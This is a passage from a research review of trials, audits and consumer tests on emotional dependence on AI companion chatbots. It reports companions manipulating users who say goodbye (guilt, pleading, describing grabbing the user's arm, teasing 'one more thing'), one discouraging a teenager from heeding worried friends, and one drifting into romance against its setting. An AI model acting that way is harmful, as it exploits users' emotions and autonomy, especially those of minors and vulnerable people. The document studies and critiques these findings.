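The comparison between versions is more useful than the total. Kirk and colleagues express it as a "number needed to harm", an epidemiological measure equal to 1 divided by the difference in risk. The number was 20 for relationship-seeking models, meaning that for every 20 people who used one instead of a relationship-avoiding model, one extra person showed the pattern, a difference of 5 percentage points. The number fell to 12, a difference of about 8 percentage points, when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model were compared with people who discussed politics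 with a cold one. Most companion apps on sale combine a relationship-seeking model with emotional topics. A small study could easily miss an effect of this size, but it would involve a great many people in a product with millions of users.

### Wellbeing and emotional topics

People did not end the month happier or less lonely, which makes their growing attachment harder to defend. Kirk and colleagues gave standard questionnaires on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing before and after the month, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking changed the emotional score by −0.02 standard deviations and the social score by +0.05, neither detectably different from zero. Participants did feel somewhat better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking model, by about 3 points out of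 100 more than with a relationship-avoiding one, but this benefit also shrank over the weeks.

Some effects of conversation topic were larger than those of the model's manner. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the model more (+8.6 points, against +2.7 for relationship-seeking), and the gap widened over the month. They also expected to seek more AI companionship in future (+7.4). Yet emotional topics did not clearly increase separation distress (+1.9, p = 0.126). Reliance here means wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, using its information or acting on its advice, so a person could rely on the AI without minding much when the service ends.

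Surprisingly, participants who discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health after a month than those who discussed politics (−0.09 standard deviations). The political group had better emotional health than people who had only one conversation, but the emotional group did not, so Kirk and colleagues describe the result as a missed benefit rather than direct harm. I would not put much weight on that interpretation, because it relies on comparing two trials and participants were not randomly assigned between them.

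### Memory made little difference

Memory is the chatbot version of Fogg's tailoring. It had no effect on participants' wellbeing or on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model, though one might expect it to deepen any bond. Participants did notice it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose model had memory scored 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 33 for those whose model did not.

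Kirk and colleagues describe memory's effects on attachment as null for most measures. The exceptions they name are improvements in "some markers of relational health" over time, a shift of about 3 points towards seeing the model as a friend, and a similarly small increase in how conscious AI seemed. They do not list separation distress or goodbyes among the exceptions. This is weaker than reporting zero effect for each, but if memory had made the model much harder to part with, they would surely have made that a headline result.

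They offer a partial explanation. Participants thought relationship-seeking models remembered more about them, even when those models had no memory. A chatbot that asks how someone is doing may make that person feel known even if it has no stored information about them.

Participants also built up little history with the chatbot in twenty short conversations. The trial did not cover people who had confided in a character for two years or had designed the character themselves, and these users have far more to lose.

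### A trend across 100 models

The participants' model was adjusted in a laboratory. To place ordinary chatbots on the same λ scale, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model released in 2025 matched the participants' model at a λ of about 0.28.

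Attachment peaked at +0.5 among the five strengths in the trial, and 0.28 is about midway between the unaltered model and that peak. If the trend continued for another year or so, typical models would have reached the peak. But the list ends in 2025, and developers can change a model's manner quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update. The scores also come from a language model grading replies to test prompts, and they don't show whether users became more dependent.

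How general-purpose assistants behave towards users matters because most people who want company from AI use them. A third of the British adults in the main trial had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. Of these, 68% had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product built for companionship.

### Voice, topic and time spent

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, measured emotional dependence more fully in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Their 1-to-5 dependence scale covers both distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. A separate scale measured problematic use.

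The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke to a professional-sounding voice, or spoke to a more expressive and emotionally responsive one. They discussed whatever they liked, a set personal question each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or a set impersonal question each day (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

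Unlike Kirk's participants, these participants could keep chatting past the minimum, so the trial measures engagement. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day by text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Fogg's account predicts this ordering because speech carries social cues that text lacks. Another possible explanation is that speaking an exchange aloud can take longer than reading it.

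Groups that spent more minutes with the chatbot were not more dependent on it. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people who used either voice scored lower on dependence than people who typed, after the researchers adjusted for time spent (by 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one). This difference shrank among heavier users. People who discussed personal questions were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent.

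These differences are small, and the adjustment for time is a problem. Because the voice groups talked for longer, a person who typed for six minutes a day was unusually keen for her group, while a person who spoke for six minutes was average. Matching people on minutes therefore compares keen typists with average talkers, and the typists could look more dependent even if typing had no effect. The team revised the paper that October, so the March figures may not be final. The safest reading is that the trial gives no good reason to think voice makes people more dependent.

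The most widely reported result is that participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were more dependent at the end, with a coefficient of 0.10. They also showed more problematic use, were lonelier and socialised less. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and their average daily use ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. The result therefore doesn't establish that longer use causes dependence. A person who already felt drawn to the chatbot would talk to it for longer, and so would someone whose partner had just moved out.

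Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting score, which helps a little. However, they took the starting score for dependence after a week of use, when some people may already have begun to depend on the chatbot, and no starting score can account for what happens to a person in week three. To test the causal claim, they would have had to assign some people to talk for five minutes and others for thirty.

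All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how using ChatGPT compares with using no chatbot. Across the whole sample, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Dependence was low at the start, averaging 1.45 out of 5, so a few people with high scores may have produced much of the association between dependence and time spent using the chatbot.

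### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 adults to either talk to Replika or play New York Times word games (Wordle, Connections and the Mini crossword) for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the study.

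The groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on. Among those who replied, 14 of 65 Replika users (22%) had continued, compared with 40 of 65 game players (62%). By then, six people were still talking to Replika and 26 were still playing. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games, and it was considerably less so.

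In this sample, the companion app with its talking character retained fewer people than the puzzle games, though both had several features on Fogg's list, including rewards for taking part, something new each day and prompts to subscribe. This is evidence against the idea that companion apps hook anyone who tries them.

But continued use is engagement, not dependence. The researchers did not ask the 14 remaining Replika users how they would feel without it, and a serious problem in two or three of them would not show up in the averages. The participants had also joined a paid study rather than sought out a companion. The researchers told them to leave sensitive and identifying details out of the conversation, which is sensible for privacy but excludes much of what people tell a companion in confidence.

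Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used a general chatbot in a social and emotional way each day while 60 others carried on as normal. The daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. This fits the word-game result and is a reason not to treat the growing attachment in Kirk's trial as dependence already under way.

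### A chatbot, a stranger and a journal

The participants nearest in age to teenagers were 296 students in their first term at the University of British Columbia (UBC). UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the researchers assigned each student one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot, or writing one sentence in a journal. The team built the chatbot, called Sam, on principles from relationship science, according to Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025).

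Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop of about 9%. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing the one-sentence journal did. Li told UBC that the team had expected Sam to be about as helpful as a stranger.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, raises two objections. The paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam retained any information from one day to the next. The meeting seems the more serious problem, because a student who texts someone from her own campus might run into them and may be looking forward to it. Kirk's trial suggests that memory would not have improved Sam's results.

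De Freitas's own experiments had been more favourable. Talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely immediately afterwards, about as much as talking to a human stranger did. This relief recurred each day for a week but did not build up. Both sets of results could be true if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening but does not reduce it in the longer term. A lonely student would then have a reason to return the next night. The UBC trial measured loneliness, not dependence, so whether this happened to anyone is unknown.

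### Social cues, tailoring and ease of access

Social cues have the strongest support in these trials. The taxonomy predicts that a warm character holds people more than a neutral one, and Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour by the chatbot increased separation distress and the wish for more AI companionship. This is causal evidence that the cues, as a group, increase something close to dependence. The prediction needs correcting, however, because moderate cues held people more than strong ones did. It is also unclear whether the cues prolong conversations, because Kirk's trial used a fixed schedule and the speech and text conditions in Fang's trial differed in more than warmth.

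The two trials conflict somewhat, as the expressive voice apparently did not make Fang's participants more dependent. Perhaps this is because the comparison groups differed. Kirk's coldest models were colder than anything most people use, while Fang's text group used ordinary ChatGPT, which may already have been warm enough that a livelier voice added little. Neither team asked whether people felt guilty about leaving, although under the taxonomy such cues would reduce autonomy through that guilt.

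The evidence on tailoring mostly goes against the prediction. Giving the model memory for a month did not make it more likeable, and apparently did little to make it harder to give up. Customised characters and longer histories are untested, and so is memory in an app that pleads with users to stay. Memory could matter a good deal in such an app, even though it did little in a trial where there was no reason for the model to plead, because De Freitas predicts that anything that deepens attachment, including personalisation, will make a chatbot's displays of distress at a goodbye more effective.

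The trials provide almost no evidence on ease of access, which Fogg calls reduction, because no team varied how quickly or at what hours the chatbot would answer. The follow-up to the word games provides some indirect evidence. More people went back to Wordle, which offers one new puzzle a day, than to Replika, which will chat at any time and for as long as the user likes.

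## Tests of companion apps on sale

In the comparison of Replika with word games, researchers measured what happened to the participants. Others have audited the apps themselves by opening accounts on products anyone can download, then recording and classifying what appears on the screen. An audit can establish whether apps on sale have the features that the taxonomy predicts, and how common those features are. Researchers also need an experiment to find out how the features affect people, and one team has run both an audit and an experiment.

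### How six apps answer a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied the moment when a user tries to leave. People can close an app without saying goodbye, so the team first checked how often users say it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer ones. Goodbyes became more common as conversations grew longer, and appeared in more than half of the longest. An app that responds manipulatively to goodbyes will therefore do so most often with its most engaged users.

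The researchers audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a character. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, each from a new conversation, and classified the manipulative ones under six tactics.

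- Premature exit: making the user feel that she is leaving too soon.
- Fear of missing out: hinting at a benefit or reward for staying.
- Emotional neglect: implying that her departure hurts the chatbot.
- Pressure to respond: pressing her for an answer with direct questions.
- Ignoring the goodbye: carrying on as if she had not said it.
- Restraint: writing as if she could not leave without permission, for instance by describing the character grabbing her arm.

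PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, gave none.

The overall figure of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish. Across all six apps, the share would be 31%. An earlier abstract gave 43% without explanation; that matches the share if Chai is also excluded (347 of 800). This report uses 37% because the current abstract does, and Harvard's April 2026 announcement of a talk, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, gives the share as "over one-third".

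The abstract also calls these "real farewells", although no real user wrote them. The chats lasted only four exchanges, and many people would say "leaving already?" to a friend who left that soon. This may partly explain why premature exit was the most common tactic. The rate could be higher or lower after an hour's conversation.

Flourish's clean record shows that a companion can let users leave without trying to keep them, and De Freitas and his colleagues take it as a sign that manipulative design is not inevitable. But Flourish and Chai, the two apps with the lowest rates, were also the two that the researchers reached through an API, a connection for other programs. A chatbot may not behave the same way behind an API as it does in the app. This might explain Chai's low rate, which is otherwise rather surprising because the company had openly selected replies to prolong conversations.

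It is also unclear who is responsible for the replies. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Users create many of Character.AI's characters, so a possessive reply may come from a user's description of a jealous boyfriend rather than from anything the company did. The researchers say they don't know whether the behaviour comes from training, from developers' instructions or from a side effect of either. Fogg's definition of persuasion requires intent, so we can't call these replies persuasion until we know where they come from.

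### What the tactics do to someone who is leaving

To test whether such replies keep people chatting, the researchers recruited 1,161 American adults with an average age of 42. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, and was then told to send a goodbye. Jessie responded with a randomly assigned reply, either a friendly farewell or one of five modelled on those found in the audit. Participants could then click a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

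The table shows the results alongside the audit. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which other people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | None | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
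| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's headline claim, that they raised engagement "by up to 14×", holds only for the number of messages sent by people who read that Jessie wanted to say "one more thing". They sent 3.60 messages on average, against 0.23 after the neutral farewell, which is nearly 16 times as many, or an increase of more than 14 times. The multiple is so large mainly because almost nobody writes anything after a neutral farewell. The same group stayed about six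 times as long, which meant 82 extra seconds. The other tactics added 26 to 47 seconds.

Participants also rated how they had felt on reading the reply, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words in every manipulative group, but not for the extra time, which fits people sending a quick complaint. Enjoyment accounted for none of the extra engagement. These estimates are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, and asked about the feelings only after the conversation ended.

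Guilt did not explain the results either, although the taxonomy predicts that warm social cues make users feel guilty about leaving. The researchers had doubted that users would feel much guilt after knowing a character for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a character for a year may well feel more.

The conversations suggest that many people kept writing out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, excluding participants who left without writing again after Jessie's reply. Of this group, 42.8% answered politely, 30.5% out of curiosity and 14.8% with annoyance, and some fitted more than one category. One participant told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Most of the group (75.4%) repeated that they wanted to leave, so a good part of the extra "engagement" consisted of people saying goodbye again.

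Another experiment, with 1,160 adults, tested whether the hint of "one more thing" is more effective after a longer conversation. The hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. The researchers conclude that the tactic works without an established relationship, which is plausible for a tactic that relies on curiosity. But both conversations were first meetings, so the result is little guide to the effect of pleading from a character that someone has known for months.

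### What it costs the company, and what it has to do with dependence

The table's last column comes from an experiment on what companies risk by using these tactics. Each of 1,137 adults read a short exchange from an invented app called Companiona and rated it. Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more inclined to leave the app, warn others about it and think it deserved a lawsuit. The hint of something more did the company no detectable harm on any measure, and premature exit had only a small effect on how liable people thought the company was. These ratings are reactions to a few lines about an imaginary product. The neutral reply was also a curt "Okay. That's all for now", so the hint might have looked worse next to a friendlier goodbye.

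Still, it is worrying that the reply that kept people chatting longest was also the one they minded least. A company that tracked both time spent chatting and complaints would probably drop the arm-grabbing reply and keep the hint. The most blatant version was not the most effective, as with the warmth settings in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

According to the announcement of De Freitas's talk, curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive an intent to manipulate. This defence may be weaker in children. All the participants were adults, and the researchers say adolescents still need to be studied.

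Staying in a chat for another minute does not amount to dependence. The researchers did not ask participants whether they would miss Jessie, and they would be unlikely to after fifteen minutes. If the most effective hint worked every night, it would add about eight hours of chatting a year, but users would surely learn to ignore a hint that never led to anything. The needier replies lengthened the conversation, but in the other experiment they made people want to give up the app, so they might even weaken a bond. The tactics do affect autonomy on a small scale, because they delay people who have said they are leaving. Even this effect is slightly artificial, because the researchers decided when participants should say goodbye.

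Only the hint closely fits Fogg's idea of suggestion, and the researchers compared different wordings straight after the goodbye without testing whether the timing matters. The polite second goodbyes fit better under what Fogg called social dynamics, the habits of dealing with other people. Restraint imitates coercion, which he excluded from persuasion, although a chatbot that describes a hand on the user's arm can't physically hold them. The hint made up just 16% of the manipulative replies in the audit, so "suggestion" poorly describes most of what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

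### Dark patterns in five apps

The farewell tactics are examples of what designers call dark patterns. The term originally described tricks in shops and apps, such as a "no thanks" button in tiny grey type. *Playing Games with My Heart*, an evaluation by Rauh and colleagues, defines a dark pattern as any interface that changes the user's choices, or manipulates the information she gets, in a way that benefits the designer and harms her welfare. This definition avoids Fogg's problem of proving the designer's intent, but it requires a judgement about what is bad for the user.

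The team began with more than 130 companion apps and chose the five with the most users that focused on simulated relationships and let users customise their characters. One researcher followed the same script in each app, first signing up, then using everything that was free, then paying for a subscription and cancelling it. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. The whole team annotated the sign-up stage using a template of questions, then revised the template. Two people then independently annotated recordings of the free and paid stages and compared notes.

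The template divided dark patterns into those involving information, such as missing or misleading statements, and those involving choices, such as hidden or lopsided options. It also had an open question for anything else. The last column below shows a separate count of human-like design, such as a character that claims to be hungry.

| App | Information | Choices | Outside the template | All dark patterns | Human-like design |
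|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 51 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 18 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 19 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | 58 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 | 171 |

Many of the 187 patterns that the template did cover concern money. In the first group, the most common problems were missing information (28 cases) and unclear information (26), often about what a subscription included. In the second group, 53 of the 100 cases were lopsided presentation, typically a large "subscribe" button beside a small "X". A teenager who pays for a subscription by mistake has good reason to complain, but the mistaken payment is not a sign of dependence.

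The patterns outside the template are more relevant here. Replika's character keeps a "diary" of what it did and thought while the user was away. Some entries seemed designed to draw the user into particular topics and more personal disclosures. In Replika, Linky and Paradot, relationship levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy", so users earn affection by using the app. Annotators also recorded a character thanking the user after a purchase, but disagreed about whether this was a dark pattern or just politeness.

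Nearly a third of the dark patterns fell outside a template based on earlier work on websites, social media and games. This suggests that older lists, including Fogg's, omit much of what companion apps do. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because annotators also used the open question for familiar things they were unsure about, such as pop-up advertisements.

Some of the findings closely match Fogg's tools. All five apps used "playing by appointment", a video game term for giving people reasons to come back regularly. Linky and Paradot paid users in the app's own currency to turn on notifications. Linky then sent dozens a day, and turning them off meant finding at least four settings on two screens. HiWaifu's counterpart to the manipulative farewell was a fixed pop-up that invited the user to talk to similar characters whenever she closed a chat. This is suggestion in Fogg's sense,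 and it would be easy for an engineer to remove.

The number of dark patterns in an app is a poor guide to how well it keeps people using it, because a misleading sentence about prices and a slot machine each count as one. Replika had the most dark patterns of the five apps evaluated, yet in Guingrich and Graziano's trial it retained fewer people than the word games did. The trial and the evaluation may have involved different versions of Replika, but if a high count were enough to keep people using an app, Replika should have retained more people than the games.

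Rauh and her colleagues also searched 13,984 reviews on Google's app store for comments about the behaviours they had recorded. In the reviews that matched most closely, users praised human-like design more often than they complained about it. Users may lose autonomy without noticing, or may not lose any. The most common complaints were about technical failures, and several reviewers were upset that a character had forgotten what they told it. These users may have cared more about memory than the participants in Kirk's trial did, though people also write angry reviews when something they paid for doesn't work.

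### Counting buttons and sampling replies

An outsider can't always tell whether a human-like feature is a fixed part of an app or generated by a model. Of the 171 cases in this evaluation, 67 were in the interface and 84 were in text or images that a model had generated. The researchers couldn't determine the source of the other 20. A notification that says a character misses the user might be a stock sentence or a newly generated one, and both look the same on the screen.

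An auditor can count an app's fixed features more or less completely. Another team with the same version of Linky would find the same slot machine, even if they disagreed about what to call it. But no auditor can count every reply an app might generate. When the researcher told each app that he or she was going to unsubscribe and delete it, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user. Replika's asked what was behind the decision. HiWaifu's tried to make the user feel a little guilty but did not press further, and Paradot produced a picture of a character with a blank expression and no text. Each of these was a single reply, and another attempt might have gone differently. Rauh and her colleagues say they did not test the models systematically.

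De Freitas's 200 replies per app are a much better sample, but chance alone could still move the rates for the five apps with manipulative replies by about 5 to 7 percentage points either way. Flourish gave no manipulative replies, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. An app that pleaded with users at one goodbye in 500 would show no pleading in about two of every three tests of 200 goodbyes. With millions of users, it would still plead with many people. Larger samples would help, but not with models like those of Williams and colleagues, which manipulated only a vulnerable minority of users.

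### Six weeks with three invented users

Both audits used short conversations. *Synthetic Empathy* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), reports longer tests that a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po carried out with BEUC. Over six weeks between December 2025 and the end of January 2026, testers held unscripted conversations of about half an hour, playing one invented user per app. Mark, who wanted a girlfriend, used Replika. Maya, who wanted advice about her mental health and relationship violence, used a "therapist" character on Character.AI. Anna, a minor, used My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat.

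These tests were not fully independent of the evaluation of the five apps. The AI Accountability Lab, which carried out that evaluation, says in its *Policy Brief on AI Companions* that it shared its developing findings with outside organisations, and it lists BEUC among those it engaged with. Agreement between the tests and the evaluation is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had had no contact.

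The testers found several fixed features that encourage frequent use. Snapchat switches My AI on automatically and pins it to the top of the user's chat list. Replika gives points for every message and more for longer ones. Character.AI sent Maya emails and follow-up messages after a period of inactivity, even though she had described abuse and suicidal thoughts.

Replika's paywall was harder to classify. The app asked users to subscribe more often when a conversation grew emotional or sexual, while the character kept talking without acknowledging the requests. In Fogg's terms this is suggestion, with the generated conversation providing the moment for an offer that appears on a fixed screen. The pattern is visible only when someone examines the screens and the replies together.

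What the testers saw also depended on how long they used an app. Replika began cautiously with Mark and challenged his more dangerous opinions. Once their conversations became personal, it moved towards a romantic relationship and proposed dates, although he was using the "friend" setting. Its objections to violent fantasies weakened over the weeks. A four-message test would have recorded only its early caution. Maya's "therapist" promised confidentiality. It suggested getting help elsewhere but gave no details and presented itself as adequate support. My AI refused romance with Anna every time and directed her to trusted adults, though it sometimes ended conversations abruptly when she was distressed.

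We can't conclude from this that My AI is the safest of the three, because the testers tried each invented user on only one app. They also improvised, so they may have pushed harder in some conversations than in others. BEUC goes too far when it says the tests highlighted how easily users fall into emotional dependency and addictive use. The testers recorded app behaviour that could plausibly make someone dependent, but they were playing invented users, so the tests couldn't show how easily real users become dependent.

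The age checks are firmer evidence because anyone can repeat them. Character.AI and My AI both refused an account to someone who gave an age below their limit, then accepted the same email address when the person gave an older age, though Character.AI required one more step or a cleared browser. Replika permanently blocked the address. When testers hinted during a chat that they were younger than they had claimed, Replika interrupted the chat to ask whether they were over 18, while the other two continued. Character.AI had banned minors from open-ended chat only weeks before these tests began, but such a ban protects only users the company identifies as minors.

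### Tests with teenagers' accounts

Common Sense Media has done the most testing from a teenager's point of view. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) announced assessments of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions, conducted with specialists at Stanford's medical school. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025) reports that Snapchat's chatbot was also assessed. Torney told the Senate that the testers used "teen-modeled accounts". Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes both single questions and longer exchanges that imitate what young people ask.

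Common Sense Media rated the risk of these companions to under-18s as unacceptable. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Companions Are Not Kids' Friends* reports that the testers easily got round the age checks on Nomi and Replika and the protections for teenagers on Character.AI. In November 2025 Common Sense Media published a further assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage test accounts with whatever protections those services offered. It found that the assistants missed warning signs of mental illness, which matters for companionship because many teenagers confide in general assistants.

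Most of these tests looked for harmful content, such as sexual role-play, dangerous advice or encouragement of self-harm, so a chatbot could pass them all and still be very hard to give up. One finding, however, bears directly on dependence. When a tester mentioned that real friends were worried about how much she used the companion, it discouraged her from listening to them. Conflict with friends is one of Griffiths's signs of addiction. The reply, like the remark about Ella in Nora's invented evening, doesn't clearly fit any of Fogg's tools. It arguably threatens a teenager's autonomy more than another minute of chat does, because it undermines people who might help her stop.

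The published summary gives examples but no rates, so how often this happens is unknown. Common Sense Media also campaigns for legal limits on these products, which gives it a reason to look hard for failures. A transcript of a chatbot disparaging a child's friends is damning whoever collected it, but the group's motive makes it more important to know how many conversations had no such problems.

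Common Sense Media's own survey of teenagers is a reason for caution about effects. Among those who used companions, 80% spent more time with real friends than with the chatbot, although 31% of teenagers found conversations with companions at least as satisfying as those with friends. Most teenagers may never see the replies that the testers drew out, or may laugh at them. The harm may be concentrated in the remaining fifth, or some of those teenagers may have had few friends to begin with. A tester with a teenager's account can record a companion's advice to ignore a worried friend, but researchers would have to follow real teenagers to learn who takes that advice.

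## An experiment with young adolescents, and surveys over time

Very few researchers have run experiments on how children respond to different styles of chatbot. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, came closest to the adult trials. They asked 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, to read two conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, classmates have ignored the student's ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to talk to them about it. The researchers had GPT-4.5 write transcripts of almost the same length and randomised which one each person read first.

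One chatbot has a warm, relational style and tells the student, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other has a style that Kim and colleagues call transparent. It is kind but impersonal, and it mentions its own limits: "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". In Fogg's terms, the experiment compares strong social cues with weak ones.

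After each transcript, the children rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

| What the children rated | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

When the researchers asked which chatbot they would rather talk to, 66.8% of the children chose the relational one, 13.8% chose the transparent one, and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents were more cautious when choosing for their child, with 53.4% choosing the relational chatbot and 28.8% the transparent one. These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither. When those children are included, about 60% of children chose the relational chatbot.

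The wording of the question may partly explain the difference between children and parents. Children chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", but the parents' form described one as the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the other as the honest "helper". Some parents may have chosen the helper because it was described as honest.

The children's ratings are good evidence that style affects first impressions, because each child rated both versions and the order was random. But the children only read someone else's conversation. Kim and colleagues did not measure dependence and acknowledge that their data do not directly indicate emotional reliance. First impressions may also be a poor guide to dependence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults' liking for the warmer models faded while their separation distress grew.

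The two chatbots also differ in several ways. The transparent one disclaims feelings but also has a cooler tone, and either could have reduced closeness. Kim and colleagues suggest that companies could add such disclaimers without making a chatbot cold. They may be right, but they didn't test a chatbot that was both warm and open about having no feelings. They cite earlier work in which children felt less close to a social robot that said it was a machine. This suggests that the disclaimer has some effect of its own, unlike the warning about insincere praise in Fogg and Nass's flattery experiment.

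### Was the plainer chatbot equally helpful?

Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both chatbots similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). But a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality. The non-significant result also looks doubtful, because the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which was significant.

The p-value comes from a model that adjusts for the children's characteristics. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough check without that adjustment. Each child rated both chatbots, so the standard error of the gap depends on how strongly a child's two ratings were correlated. Even under the least favourable assumption about that correlation, the gap is about three times its standard error (p ≈ 0.002).

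The adjustment may explain the discrepancy. If researchers enter age in such a model without first subtracting the average age, the test of style estimates the gap for a child aged zero. The result for human-likeness is similarly odd, because its gap is nearly as large as the one for closeness, but its test statistic is 5, compared with 94 for closeness.

The children therefore probably found the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful. This weakens the case that companies could make chatbots plainer without making them less helpful to young users. The loss looks modest, since the transparent chatbot still scored 3.88 out of 5, but a child who notices the difference might move to a warmer app.

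### Other experiments with minors, and why long ones are rare

Most chatbot trials with young people test a treatment. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of such trials with adolescents and young adults, reports that the chatbots' effectiveness varied with three design features, including the use of reminders. But the trials measured distress and healthy behaviour, so the result does not show whether reminders make young people dependent on the chatbot. *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the published plan for a randomised trial of a chatbot intended to reduce dependence on other technology.

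A school experiment comes closer to the kind of test needed for dependence, although it did not involve companionship. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes how researchers gave high-school students a GPT-4 mathematics tutor and later took it away. Students who had used a version resembling ordinary ChatGPT did better during practice but worse once it was gone. A version that gave hints instead of answers reduced this loss. A trial of companion chatbots would also need to compare designs and then observe what happens without the product. However, this experiment measured performance in mathematics, not whether students missed the tutor.

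Other studies have given children chatbots with companion-like features. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, includes chatbots that introduced themselves as "your AI friend" and others that posed as adolescents with worries so that users would share their own. The review treats such personas and offers of companionship as drivers of anthropomorphism, but whether they also lead to dependence is a separate question.

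No published trial appears to have randomly assigned minors to different companion chatbots for a month. The main obstacle is probably ethical. Unlike a treatment trial, which researchers expect to help participants, this one would require giving 13-year-olds a warm chatbot that the researchers suspect makes people dependent. Some participants might also tell the chatbot about self-harm, so someone would have to monitor the conversations every day. Kim and colleagues needed a parent's consent and the child's agreement even for a fifteen-minute survey.

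Neugnot-Cerioli also notes that companies share too little data with researchers and that models can change substantially while a study is still collecting answers. If a month-long trial takes a year to publish, the chatbot it tested may no longer exist by then.

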